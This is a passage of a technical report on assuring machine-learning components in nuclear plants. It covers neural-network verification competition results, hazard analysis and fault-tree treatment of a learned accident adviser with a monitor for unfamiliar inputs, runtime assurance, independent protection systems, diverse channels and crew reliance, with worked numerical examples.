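*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks that range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Eleven teams took part, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, which are inputs that violate the required property.

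| Network's task | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise a small drone | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Estimate the remaining life of a machine component | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Predict power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classify small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
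| Classify large images (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network was not the hardest to verify. Verifying it meant checking whether a classification could change if between one and all 150,528 of an image's pixel values varied within set limits. When the set of allowed images is small enough, most ReLUs stay on the same side of zero, so the solver has few cases to check. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 problems, also left out those that a basic linear method could solve, which makes scores on the remaining problems look worse.

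The component-life networks are the closest to plant monitoring. Collins Aerospace, which supplied them, asked whether a network's estimate stays stable when 2 to 16 sensor inputs change by 5% to 40%, whether it moves in the right direction as readings shift, and whether it stays within an expected range under given conditions. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, and 17 of the answers were counterexamples. A maintenance engineer could use those to see which small changes in the readings produce an unacceptable estimate.

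A controller is harder to verify because its output changes the plant, which changes its next input. The competition included 12 control problems in which the solver had to check a safety condition across a whole range of states, and the best tools solved all of them. But those systems had two to six state variables, whereas the surrogate that Lim and colleagues tested on a reactor test loop forecasts 77 quantities.

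Verification tools also contain errors. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. A false counterexample does little harm, because anyone can run the network on it and see that it does not violate the property. A false proof is dangerous, and it may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but a plant computer rounds its numbers, so a proof with a very small margin may not hold there.

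### A simulator, a specification and a region

Simulation methods can find only failures that the simulator can produce. If the simulator leaves out operators' actions, as the public accident benchmark does, subset simulation will not find a failure that begins with an operator's action, however many levels it uses. The estimated probabilities also depend on the distribution of conditions that engineers assume. In the cooling-water example, raising the standard deviation from 3 °C to 4 °C makes water above 32.8 °C about 70 times as likely.

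Formal verification can check a network by itself without a simulator, but it needs a correct specification. At Three Mile Island, the crew cut back the emergency pumps because the water level in the pressuriser was high. A solver could have proved that an automatic controller always followed the same rule, but that controller would still have uncovered the core.

The real event must also lie inside the region the proof covers. A proof for sensor readings within 10% of a recorded case does not apply to a flooded plant whose instruments have lost power.

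| Method | What it establishes | What it means if no failure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | An estimate | An upper bound on the failure probability |
| Importance sampling and subset simulation | An estimate, often from far fewer runs | The search may have missed a failure region |
| Adaptive stress testing | An example of a likely failure | The search may have missed a failure |
| Formal verification | A proof or a counterexample | No violation in the region if the proof is complete, otherwise nothing |

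Engineers can combine these methods. For example, they can centre an importance-sampling proposal on a failure found by adaptive stress testing, and add random runs to look for other failures. A proof can also reduce the amount of testing. If a proof rules out failures in conditions that make up 99% of demands, engineers can claim an overall failure probability below 1 in 100,000 by showing that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the remaining demands. At 99% confidence, that takes 4,603 failure-free tests in those conditions instead of 460,515 across all of them. But if the unproven conditions turn out to make up 5% of demands, the same tests support a claim of only 1 in 20,000. Most of the competition's proofs cover small regions around individual records, so a proof for 99% of a plant model's demands is still a long way off.

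## How does a learned component enter hazard analysis and plant risk models?

Tests, searches and proofs describe a model on its own, but a plant's risk also depends on what people and equipment do with the model's output. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) therefore counts a wrong output as a safety-related failure only if later steps do not compensate for it enough to prevent an unsafe action. Engineers use hazard analysis to list the ways a system can cause harm and trace the chains of events involved, then estimate the probability of those chains in the plant's risk assessment. The example in this section is an adviser, a model that uses a reactor's instrument readings during an accident to identify the type of accident for the crew.

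### Listing the ways the output can fail

In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers write down how each part of a system can fail, why, and what happens next. They usually rank the entries by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The adviser's output can fail in at least four ways.

| Failure | Possible cause | Effect on the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | Two accidents produce similar readings | They follow the wrong procedure |
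| Late diagnosis | The model needs several minutes of readings | They wait, or act without it |
| No diagnosis | A sensor signal is lost | They diagnose the accident themselves |
| Overconfident diagnosis | The model has no label for an unfamiliar accident | They stop looking for other causes |

Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, lists similar failures for detection systems, which can fail to identify a hazard, misclassify it or fail to signal it. Misclassifying a hazard can be worse than giving no signal. In his example, a ship's system mistakes an iceberg for floating debris and speeds up instead of steering away.

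The method suits pumps better than learned models. An engineer can trace a pump's failure to start to a short list of causes, such as lost power or a seized bearing, and deal with each one. A learned adviser that assigns one of 12 accident labels can mistake one for another in 12 × 11 = 132 ways. Some of these confusions are harmless because both accidents call for the same procedure, so engineers can rank them by consequence, but they usually cannot say which readings would trigger each one. The method also considers one failure at a time, so it can miss harm that arises when nothing has failed.

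### When every part works

In systems-theoretic process analysis, engineers first identify the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram showing what each controller controls and what feedback it receives. For each control action, they ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, take it, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe case could occur.

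*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) discusses using AI to filter the alarms that can flood a control room during a disturbance. Suppose an AI adviser diagnoses accidents, and a filter hides any alarm the diagnosis already explains. A tube ruptures in one steam generator, the adviser identifies the accident correctly, and the filter hides the expected radiation alarms. Then a tube ruptures in a second generator. This triggers the same type of alarm, so the filter hides those alarms too. The crew isolates only the first generator when both need isolating, even though the adviser, filter and crew have all done what their designers and procedures specified. Engineers could prevent this by requiring the filter to treat each generator separately.

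The diagram also shows a feedback loop. The crew acts on the adviser's diagnosis, their actions change the plant's state, and the adviser then uses data from the changed plant for its next diagnosis. If developers trained the adviser on simulations without operators' actions, as in the public accident benchmark, a crew that follows good advice can bring the plant into conditions that the training data didn't cover.

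Idaho National Laboratory (2024) applied the method to plant information systems and used a related technique to investigate an unintended start of an emergency diesel generator at a partner's plant. Shorthill and colleagues also tried using GPT models to help with the analysis of a reactor protection system. The method produces scenarios and design requirements, but no probabilities.

### The fault-tree entry

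A fault tree can supply a probability for the event "the adviser gives a wrong diagnosis and nothing flags it". Suppose that 95% of demands lie inside the adviser's training range, where it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The other 5% are unfamiliar, and it is wrong on half of them. A monitor catches a share c of the unfamiliar demands and rejects the adviser's answer. The tree then has two branches, one for each kind of demand:

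P = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5 × (1 − c).

All these numbers are invented. With c = 90%, the familiar branch contributes 0.095% and the unfamiliar branch 0.25%, for a total of about 0.35%.

| Monitor's catch rate | Undetected wrong diagnoses | Share from unfamiliar demands |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 2.6% | 96% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 93% |
| 90% | 0.35% | 72% |
| 99% | 0.12% | 21% |

At a 90% catch rate, halving the adviser's error rate on familiar accidents would lower the total by 14%, while raising the catch rate to 95% would lower it by 36%. Developers who work only on ordinary test accuracy would therefore be improving the branch that contributes less to the total.

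Multiplying 0.5 by 1 − c assumes that the monitor is equally likely to miss an unfamiliar accident whether the adviser is right or wrong about it. The total could range from 0.1%, if the adviser is right about every accident the monitor misses, to 0.6%, if it is wrong about all of them. The higher figure is more plausible, because an unfamiliar accident that closely resembles a familiar one can cause both to fail.

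It is also wrong to use the average rate of undetected errors on every path of an event tree. Undetected errors occur in 0.1% of familiar accidents and 5% of unfamiliar ones, so the average understates the rate for unfamiliar accidents by a factor of about 14. Catch rates also vary by type of accident. The SCOPE detector caught nearly all the unfamiliar accidents in four families but only 9% of boron dilutions.

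### Handing over to the crew

The calculation so far counts a rejected answer as a success, but a rejection only passes the problem to the crew. The tree needs another branch for errors in manual diagnosis. Suppose crews misdiagnose 10% of the accidents handed to them, and the monitor also rejects the adviser's answer on 5% of familiar accidents. The table compares this monitor with a stricter one.

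| Monitor | Undetected adviser errors | Crew errors after handover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.60% | – | 2.60% |
| Catches 90% of unfamiliar, rejects 5% of familiar | 0.34% | 0.93% | 1.27% |
| Catches 99% of unfamiliar, rejects 30% of familiar | 0.09% | 3.35% | 3.44% |

The stricter monitor almost eliminates undetected errors, but it makes diagnosis worse overall than having no monitor, because it hands crews many accidents that the adviser would have diagnosed correctly. The first monitor reduces errors only if crews misdiagnose fewer than 24% of the accidents it hands over, because the adviser would have misdiagnosed 24% of them.

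A 10% error rate may be optimistic for unfamiliar accidents, and it may rise as people come to rely on the adviser. Bye asks whether operators who mostly monitor a plant will keep the skills to intervene.

He also points out that people can trust a system that is wrong and distrust one that is right. The table assumes that crews believe every answer the monitor accepts. If they reject 10% of the right answers and misdiagnose 10% of those accidents, they add 0.9 percentage points of error, more than twice the adviser's undetected errors under the first monitor.

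### Updating the risk while the system runs

An ordinary fault tree uses average probabilities, but the monitor's output is evidence about the accident in progress. In the example with the first monitor, the probability that the adviser is wrong is 24% if the monitor rejects its advice and 0.4% if the monitor accepts it. Dynamic safety assurance feeds such evidence into a risk model during operation.

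Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, tested this approach on a simulated platoon, a line of self-driving vehicles following one with a human driver. A neural network read speed-limit signs, and a method called SafeML checked whether each image resembled the training images for the sign that the network had reported. SafeML compares distributions of values. This version used the Wasserstein distance, which for a single variable is

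W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx,

where F(x) and G(x) are the shares of new and training values that are no greater than x. If every temperature reading drifted up by two degrees, the distance would be two degrees. SafeML then draws random samples and finds the share of them whose distance from the training data is at least as large as the new image's. If this share, the p-value, is 0.01 or less for any of the three colour channels, SafeML flags the image as unfamiliar.

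The flag is one input to a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. The other inputs are the reported sign, the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. The network gives probabilities for six states, from "fully safe" to a critical machine-learning failure that calls for a simpler form of cruise control.

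Without SafeML, "fully safe" could remain the most probable state after the neural network misread a sign. Its probability in that case was 42%, the same as for a sign the network had read correctly. When SafeML flagged an image and the speed and distance looked normal, the probability of the critical state was 54%, compared with 4% without a flag.

These results show that a warning about the model can change the assessed state of the whole system, but they don't measure how reliable the warning is. SafeML flagged eight of the ten published cases, and two of those flags were false alarms on signs the network had read correctly. The discussion describes the two unflagged images as errors that SafeML missed, but the results list the correct sign for both. Arshadizadeh and colleagues focused on images that the network had misread, so the cases cannot provide a general catch rate or false-alarm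 rate. The 54% depends on the probabilities built into the Bayesian network and is not a measured failure frequency. Because the flag is either on or off, a slightly unusual image also raises the risk as much as a completely black one.

The method would need changes before it could monitor a reactor adviser. Arshadizadeh and colleagues consider false alarms non-disruptive because the vehicles fall back to a cautious mode, but in a control room the fallback is manual diagnosis, which is also prone to error. The method also ignores the order of values because it compares their distributions. A pressure that falls steadily from 150 to 120 bar takes the same values as one that rises steadily from 120 to 150, so the Wasserstein distance between the two records is zero. Engineers would have to add rates of change to the inputs.

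### Risk models from Idaho and Oak Ridge

Shorthill and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory propose estimating a learned model's chance of success on each input with their distance monitor, DARE:

r = Q × μ,

where Q is the model's performance on its training data and μ, between 0 and 1, is its average closeness to nearby training examples. They first tried to turn r into a conventional reliability curve over u demands, Q exp(−(1 − r)u). With Q = 1 and μ = 0.95, this falls from 95% after one demand to less than 1% after 100. They object that software does not wear out with use. A falling curve is reasonable for the chance of completing all 100 demands without an error, but a fault tree needs the chance of failure on a single demand. Their alternative, Q times the average of μ, stays at 95% however many demands there are, though they acknowledge that it may be incomplete.

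A more basic problem is that r, like the score from the earlier LADDR monitor, is not the probability that a prediction is right. In one test on simulated transients that were hotter than the training data, at least 79% of the neural network's predictions were right, though two of the study's tables disagree on the exact share. DARE accepted only 32% of all the predictions, and most of those it rejected were right. An analyst who treated r as the probability of a correct prediction would have greatly overestimated the risk.

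Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, advises against using a model's confidence values in any reliability calculation. It also warns against relying heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs, and says hazard analysis should thoroughly explore what happens when such inputs cause errors. Engineers can still trigger a handover using a distance score, which measures how far an input is from the training data. But they need separate tests to find what fraction of unfamiliar inputs the score catches, which is the figure the fault tree needs.

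Even conventional digital controls are hard to put into a risk model. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) attributes this partly to limited operating experience and inconsistent classification of failures. Idaho's BAHAMAS method estimates software failure probabilities from the chance of human error in each development task and the quality of the reviews that should catch it. The method could account for programming mistakes in the adviser, but every review of the code could miss a training set that lacks boron dilutions.

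Guler Yigitoglu, Muhlheim and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory describe a control system that uses a risk model to help make operating decisions in plants with several reactor modules. Monitoring and diagnostic tools continuously update the risk model with the health of the plant's components. If a learned monitor in such a system reported a worn pump as healthy, the risk model would underestimate the danger of every plan that used the pump, and the controller might choose one of those plans. Analysts would therefore have to include the monitor's errors in the risk model.

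### Does a probability for a systematic fault mean anything?

A frozen adviser's errors are systematic, but people who defend giving it a failure probability, such as 0.35%, treat that probability as uncertainty about which readings will arrive. The probability therefore depends on the mix of demands. If unfamiliar accidents made up 20% of demands instead of 5%, the same adviser and monitor would have an undetected error rate of 1.1%.

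The alternative is to assign a qualitative integrity level. IEC 61508 has four levels, with numerical targets for the whole safety function. For software, it calls for more rigorous development and testing at higher levels instead of a calculated failure probability. This avoids a falsely precise number that depends on a guess about future accidents. But *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) finds no standardised process for controlling risk while a model learns or relearns. A level based on how developers built the adviser would also be the same whether unfamiliar accidents made up 5% or 20% of demands.

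Leaving the adviser out of a risk model amounts to giving its errors a probability of zero. Valiaveedu recommends a deterministic check that specified inputs produce the specified outputs, together with failure probabilities for separate ranges of input. He suggests describing each probability with a beta distribution, which also shows how uncertain the probability is, but he gives no data. For example, if the adviser were wrong in 5 of 10 tests on unfamiliar accidents, a standard beta calculation would give a 95% probability that its error rate on such accidents is between 22% and 78%. The total in the fault tree would then range from 0.2% to 0.5%, even if every other number were exact.

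Bye argues that probabilistic risk assessment should apply to AI as it does to other technology. He considers 94% correct answers inadequate for nuclear process control, which he says needs failure rates of around one in a million, though he does not say whether he means per demand or per year. But an adviser's accuracy and a plant's accident rate are different quantities. In the earlier example, where other barriers back up a diagnostic aid, being wrong about 6% of accidents would add only 6 in 10 million per year to the core damage frequency. This assumes that the aid is 94% accurate in accidents, not just on routine questions, and that the other barriers work even when the crew believes the wrong diagnosis.

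## Can the rest of the plant compensate for a model that fails?

Every estimate of the danger from the adviser has assumed that other barriers stop most of its errors. Engineers can plan for these errors by restricting a model to advice, putting hard limits on its outputs, letting a simple controller take over from it, or relying on a separate protection system to shut the plant down. Each of these arrangements works only under certain conditions, and some model failures violate those conditions.

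### Advice and output limits

An advisory model can cause harm only through what a person does or fails to do. That person can stop an error only if they have enough time and can see information that the model has not already filtered. In the example of the two ruptured steam-generator tubes, the alarm filter removed the information needed to catch the error.

A hard limit is a fixed rule applied to a model's commands before they reach the machinery. If the model's command would open a valve by 40% and the rule allows 5%, the valve opens by 5%. Engineers can check the rule without understanding the model, but they can easily write one that is too weak. For example, a limit of 0.1% of full power per command still allows a rise of 6% of full power in a minute if the model sends a command every second. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller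 for Purdue University's research reactor that works within limits on power, on how fast power changes, and on how strongly its rod affects the chain reaction. But no output limit can make a model act, so a controller can stay within all its limits while leaving a cooling valve shut as the plant overheats.

Safety limits are also less dependable when the software applies them to a model's forecasts. In the semi-autonomous design for the same reactor in slides by Chatzidakis (2026), fixed rules first restrict the available actions. A neural network then forecasts the result of each remaining action, and the software scores the forecasts and rules out actions predicted to exceed safety constraints. The fixed rules still apply when the network is wrong, but a wrong forecast can let through an action that exceeds a constraint. In one test cycle, the power that Theos and colleagues predicted differed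 from the measured power by 9.2% on average. With an error of that size, the true power could be above a limit even when the forecast is at 95% of it.

Even a fixed rule depends on measurements, which can be wrong. The ultrasonic sensor that measures the position of Purdue's experimental rod picked up reflections from nearby objects and sometimes gave false positions. The team moved the sensor and averaged its readings. Averaging reduces such errors but also delays the detection of real movements.

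Physically limiting how much a control rod can affect the reactor avoids these problems. Reactors are controllable because a small share of neutrons, 0.75% in Purdue's reactor, appears with a delay. Power can rise extremely fast only if each generation of neutrons outnumbers the last by more than that share. If a rod's full travel changes the ratio between generations by less than 0.75%, no sequence of commands to that rod can cause such a rise from steady operation.

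Engineers can also keep the conventional controller and add a learned signal to it, as Rigby, Wagner and colleagues (2026) propose for difficult changes in load. The valve command is then

u = Kₚe + Kᵢ∫e dt + K_d(de/dt) + v,

where e is the gap between the target and the measurement, the K values are fixed settings, and v is the learned signal. Suppose that engineers cap v at 5% of the valve's travel and it sticks at +5%. The gap persists, so the integral keeps changing until it cancels the 5%, and the plant returns to its target. This works only if the valve has travel to spare, and it doesn't work if v swings faster than the integral can follow.

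### Switching to a simpler controller

In runtime assurance, a complex controller runs the plant while a monitor watches it. The monitor hands control to a simple, verified controller before the plant reaches a dangerous condition. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) notes that some pacemakers back up their more complex software with a hardware-only core.

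The monitor has to act early enough. Suppose that a coolant must stay below 350 °C and that a faulty controller can heat it by up to 0.5 °C per second. The monitor waits 30 seconds to confirm the fault, switching takes 5 seconds, and the backup needs another 15 to bring the rise steadily to a halt. The temperature climbs by

0.5 × (30 + 5) + ½ × 0.5 × 15 ≈ 21 °C,

so the monitor has to start reacting at about 329 °C. If normal operation reaches 330 °C, the plant will switch controllers when nothing is wrong. Waiting only 3 seconds would move the starting point to 342 °C, but a shorter wait lets through more false alarms. Theos and colleagues give an example of an anomaly check with a 5% false-alarm probability. At one check per second, that is 4,320 false alarms a day, so the software would have to combine many checks before acting.

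Communication also takes time. The Purdue system has to finish each cycle within one second, and encrypted transmission takes 390 milliseconds of that on average. For a safety switch, engineers would need to know the longest delay rather than the average. If readings stop arriving, the software can run for a while on values predicted by a model of the reactor, but it cannot detect a disturbance that begins during the gap.

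Engineers must also verify that the backup controller can recover the plant from every state in which it might take over. A controller verified only near full power may be unable to recover a plant that the learned controller has taken to low flow and high temperature.

Finally, the plant can compensate only if it has a safe state to reach. Shutting down a reactor is not enough, because the fuel still produces about 6% of its full power immediately afterwards, or 180 megawatts in a large reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts. Stopping can also be dangerous in itself, as it is for an emergency diesel generator during a loss of grid power.

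### A separate protection system

A conventional protection system compares its own sensor readings with fixed limits and shuts the plant down if any reading crosses its limit. To compensate for a learned controller that fails, the protection system must not depend on that controller for sensors, power or communication. It must also act before the controller can cause damage, even if the controller combines actions in ways that the protection system's designers never expected from a conventional controller.

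How often a protection system fails also depends on how often the controller triggers it. The American system that fails on 2.2 in 100,000 demands would fail about once in 45,000 years at one demand a year. If a learned controller caused ten demands a year, the system would fail about once in 4,500 years, even though its failure rate per demand was unchanged.

### Remote control of the Purdue reactor

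The clearest test of a learned controller backed by conventional protection took place at PUR-1, Purdue's research reactor in Indiana. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, September 2026) reported that engineers had adjusted the reactor's power remotely and automatically, for the first time in the United States. This appears to be the demonstration described in Idaho National Laboratory's press release of 13 July, *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026).

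Most of the equipment was conventional. The test used an auxiliary rod that changes the power slightly and is separate from the reactor's three control rods. Theos and colleagues describe it as indium foils in a sealed plastic container on a motorised arm. The team first adjusted the power with an automatic "digital control loop", apparently ordinary feedback control, then added a reinforcement-learning model that ran within a physics simulation of the reactor. Computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a cloud service in Virginia were linked in real time, and nobody on site moved a rod by hand.

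The learned model had no control over the protection system. A one-way data link carries readings out of the reactor's own control system but no commands into it, so outside instructions reach only the auxiliary rod. Curtiss-Wright, which supplies that control system, says the system trips the reactor automatically if certain readings exceed their limits.

The task was to smooth out small fluctuations in power, and Idaho National Laboratory gives no figures for how well either version did. The demonstration shows that engineers can connect a learned controller to a real reactor without giving it access to the safety controls, but not whether the learned controller was better than the conventional loop or how often it would fail.

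PUR-1 is also unusually easy to keep safe. It produces about as much power as ten microwave ovens use, according to Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). Its licence allows 10 kilowatts, so just after a shutdown from full power the fuel would give off about 600 watts. The fuel also sits in a large pool of water. A safe state would be much harder to maintain at a power station that copied the arrangement.

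### China's plan for an accelerator-driven reactor

The Chinese Academy of Sciences has a broader plan but has not yet reported a comparable test. It presented a road map called "AI for ADANES" at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to *China unveils AI road map to advance intelligent nuclear energy systems* (Zhang, 2026), a report from the state news agency's English service. The road map covers AI throughout the life of an Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES), a design that would breed fuel, transmute used fuel and generate power. CiADS, the facility that will test the engineering, is still under construction.

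The design's reactor is subcritical, so the chain reaction dies away unless an accelerator keeps supplying neutrons. A protection system can stop the reaction by switching off the beam, which is simple to verify, though the fuel still needs cooling afterwards. While the beam is on, power is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − k), where k is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. If k rises from 0.97 to 0.98, the same beam produces 50% more power. Zhang mentions new difficulties in coupling the systems and keeping them stable over long periods, and a learned controller would have to deal with both.

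### How much is a second channel worth?

Engineers often add a second channel that can perform the same safety function. If each of two channels fails once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But if a share β of each channel's failures has a common cause that disables both, then

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²,

where p is the failure probability of one channel. The last column of the table assumes that the common cause would disable a third channel too.

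| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two channels fail | All of three channels fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With a 10% share, two channels are about 100 times worse than the independent calculation suggests, and a third adds almost nothing.

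Separate development teams do not make failures independent. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some demands are harder than others, so if one channel fails, the demand was probably a hard one and the other channel is more likely to fail too. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure*, study this effect. Let θ(x) be the chance that a channel developed for this purpose fails on demand x. For two channels developed separately in the same way,

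P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ.

Suppose a channel fails on 10% of the hard demands, which make up 1% of all demands, and never on the others. Its overall failure probability is 1 in 1,000. Two such channels, even if developed independently, fail together on 1 in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.1²).

If the channels use different methods, the variance is replaced by the covariance between how hard demands are for one channel and how hard they are for the other. This covariance can be negative if the demands that are hard for one method are easy for the other, and the pair then fails together less often than independence would predict. According to Littlewood and Rushby, experiments by Knight and Leveson found that diversity can bring considerable benefits on average. The gain for a particular pair of channels cannot be inferred from that average.

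### Why learned models fail together

Two companies that supply diagnostic models to a plant may train them on the same simulator because neither has records of real accidents. If that simulator condenses steam too quickly, both models learn the same false pattern, whatever type of network they use. The models may also be trained on the same mislabelled examples, and in the plant they read the same sensors. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, which they attribute to a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in sensor data. Two diverse channels that both received the algorithm's output would have had the same bad data.

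Experiments described earlier show that detectors can share blind spots. Four of Aseeri's five trained copies apparently missed almost all boron dilutions, so an engineer who picked two of the five at random would have a 60% chance of getting two that almost always miss the accident. In Blakely's comparison, every kind of detector missed the same disturbance, although on the sodium loop classical statistics caught several disturbances that neural networks missed.

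Engineers can measure how much the two models' errors overlap by testing both on the same cases. Suppose each is wrong in 40 of 2,000 simulated accidents. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.8 cases. If both are wrong in 20, they share half of their errors, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.49. If that share held for models that each fail once in 1,000 demands, both would fail together about once in 2,000 demands.

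When models are this reliable, the overlap between their errors is hard to measure because there are so few errors to compare. Treating the pair as one system and counting the cases in which both fail is simpler. Showing with 95% confidence that both fail in at most one in a million cases would take about 3 million tests without a joint failure.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby offer a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. They pair a complex channel A with a channel B that is simple enough that it may contain no design faults at all. If B has no faults, it never fails, so

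P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B has a fault) = p_A × q_B,

where p_A is the probability that A fails on a demand, and q_B is the probability that B has any fault. The multiplication is valid because B's developers either left a fault in it or did not, and this does not vary from one demand to the next. Once p_A is known, learning that B has a fault does not change how often A fails. With p_A at 1 in 1,000 and q_B at 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. It holds even if B's fault affects exactly the demands on which A fails.

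The idea came from work on Sizewell B. Its computer-based primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is faultless. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that engineers might plausibly have claimed the secondary system had no design faults, and attached a probability to that claim.

A learned model could serve as channel A, because the formula needs only that channel's failure probability. That probability would still be hard to justify, especially because it depends on the operating profile. The model could hardly serve as channel B, for which Littlewood and Rushby want evidence such as a formal specification, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without failure.

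The method also applies only where either channel can bring the plant to a safe state by itself. A temperature switch can do that alongside a learned trip system, but it cannot check which of twelve accidents has occurred. q_B must also include the chance that the rule is wrong, because a channel that follows a wrong rule perfectly does not count as perfect here.

Nobody knows p_A or q_B exactly, and doubts about one often go with doubts about the other. Suppose an assessor gives even odds to two possibilities: if the developers did well, p_A is 0.0001 and q_B is 0.001, and if they did badly, the values are 0.0019 and 0.019. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, which multiply to 1 in 100,000, but the average of the two products is 1.8 in 100,000. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, returns to the problem with a channel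 that is "quasi-perfect" instead of perfect.

Adding a second channel also increases needless shutdowns, because either channel can shut down the plant. If each channel causes one needless shutdown a year, for separate reasons, the plant has two a year.

### The operator as a barrier

Operators differ from a second automatic channel because the model's output can change what they do. Suppose a crew working alone misdiagnoses 10% of accidents, the model advising it misdiagnoses 5%, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong in 0.5% of accidents, and exactly one is wrong in 14%. How often the crew's final diagnosis is wrong depends on how it settles those disagreements.

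| What the crew does when it disagrees with the adviser | Wrong final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Always keeps its own diagnosis | 10% |
| Always accepts the adviser's | 5% |
| Chooses the right one 80% of the time | 3.3% |

With these invented figures, even a crew that relies on the adviser completely does better on average than a crew without one. But it can do worse in unfamiliar accidents, which matter most. If the adviser is wrong in half of those, a crew that always follows it will be wrong in half of them too, compared with an assumed 20% for an unaided crew.

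The crew in the last row of the table also has to form its own view, which is less likely once it has seen the model's answer. If there is time, a plant could ask for the crew's diagnosis before showing the model's. *Human Factors Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Power Plants*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory, covers explanation and trust as parts of designing human-AI teams. An explanation that lists the readings behind a diagnosis gives the crew something to check, but it may also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

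Taking over from a learned controller is harder than rejecting a model's advice. An operator who spends 1,500 hours a year at the controls and has to take over once in 10,000 hours would do so about once every seven years. Almost all the practice would have to come from a training simulator, where the operator expects something to go wrong.

The time needed also varies between people. Suppose operators take a median of 60 seconds to notice a failure, understand it and act, and about two-thirds of them take between 30 and 120 seconds. About one operator in six would be too late if the plant allows 120 seconds, and half would be too late if it allows 60. A plant that allowed only 60 seconds and counted the operator as a reliable backup would have almost no barrier at that point.

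A control-room simulator can measure these rates, but the trial has to resemble long, uneventful work. If the adviser is wrong in a third of the sessions, crews will soon learn to distrust it. It is better to give each crew many correct diagnoses and then a single wrong one. Each crew can be surprised only once, so the results will be uncertain. If 9 of 30 crews follow the wrong advice, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 15% to 49%.

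### Better than what?

The strongest case for learned models is that people and conventional software also fail. No AI was involved when the crew at Three Mile Island misread the plant's condition, and the algorithm behind the Learmonth accident was conventional software. Rejecting a model because it is sometimes wrong leaves in place a system that is also sometimes wrong, possibly more often. A fair test compares the plant's performance with and without the model under the same conditions.

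A trial of a diagnostic adviser would compare crews who have it with crews who don't. If the adviser reduces misdiagnoses from 10% to 5%, the trial would need about 430 simulated accidents in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The real number would be higher because sessions with the same crew are not fully independent. The trial should also report results for unfamiliar accidents separately.

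A learned controller could prevent many disturbances and still make a plant less safe, if it also causes unusual ones that the protection system handles less reliably. Suppose the controller reduces demands on the protection system from one per reactor-year to one every two reactor-years, and the protection system fails on 1 in 100,000 of those demands. That prevents 5 accidents per million reactor-years. But suppose the controller also causes an unusual disturbance once every 100 reactor-years, and the protection system fails in 1 in 1,000 of those cases. That adds 10 accidents per million reactor-years, for a net increase of 5.

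A field trial would probably detect the learned controller's benefit but miss its harm. With about 47 reactor-years in each group, which the 94 US reactors could supply in one year, the trial would have an 80% chance of showing clearly that demands had halved. But there would be a 63% chance of seeing no unusual disturbances in the 47 reactor-years with the learned controller. The plant's engineers would therefore also have to search for such disturbances in a simulator, with the controller and the protection system connected as they would be in the plant.

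The comparison should include the best conventional alternative as well as the equipment already installed, since a plant might get the same benefit by retuning an old controller. The Purdue team could run a small version of this comparison, because it has used both a digital control loop and a learned model on the same rod. Alternating between them under matched conditions would show which holds power steadier and which reaches its limits more often.

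## How has machine learning been qualified for weld inspection?

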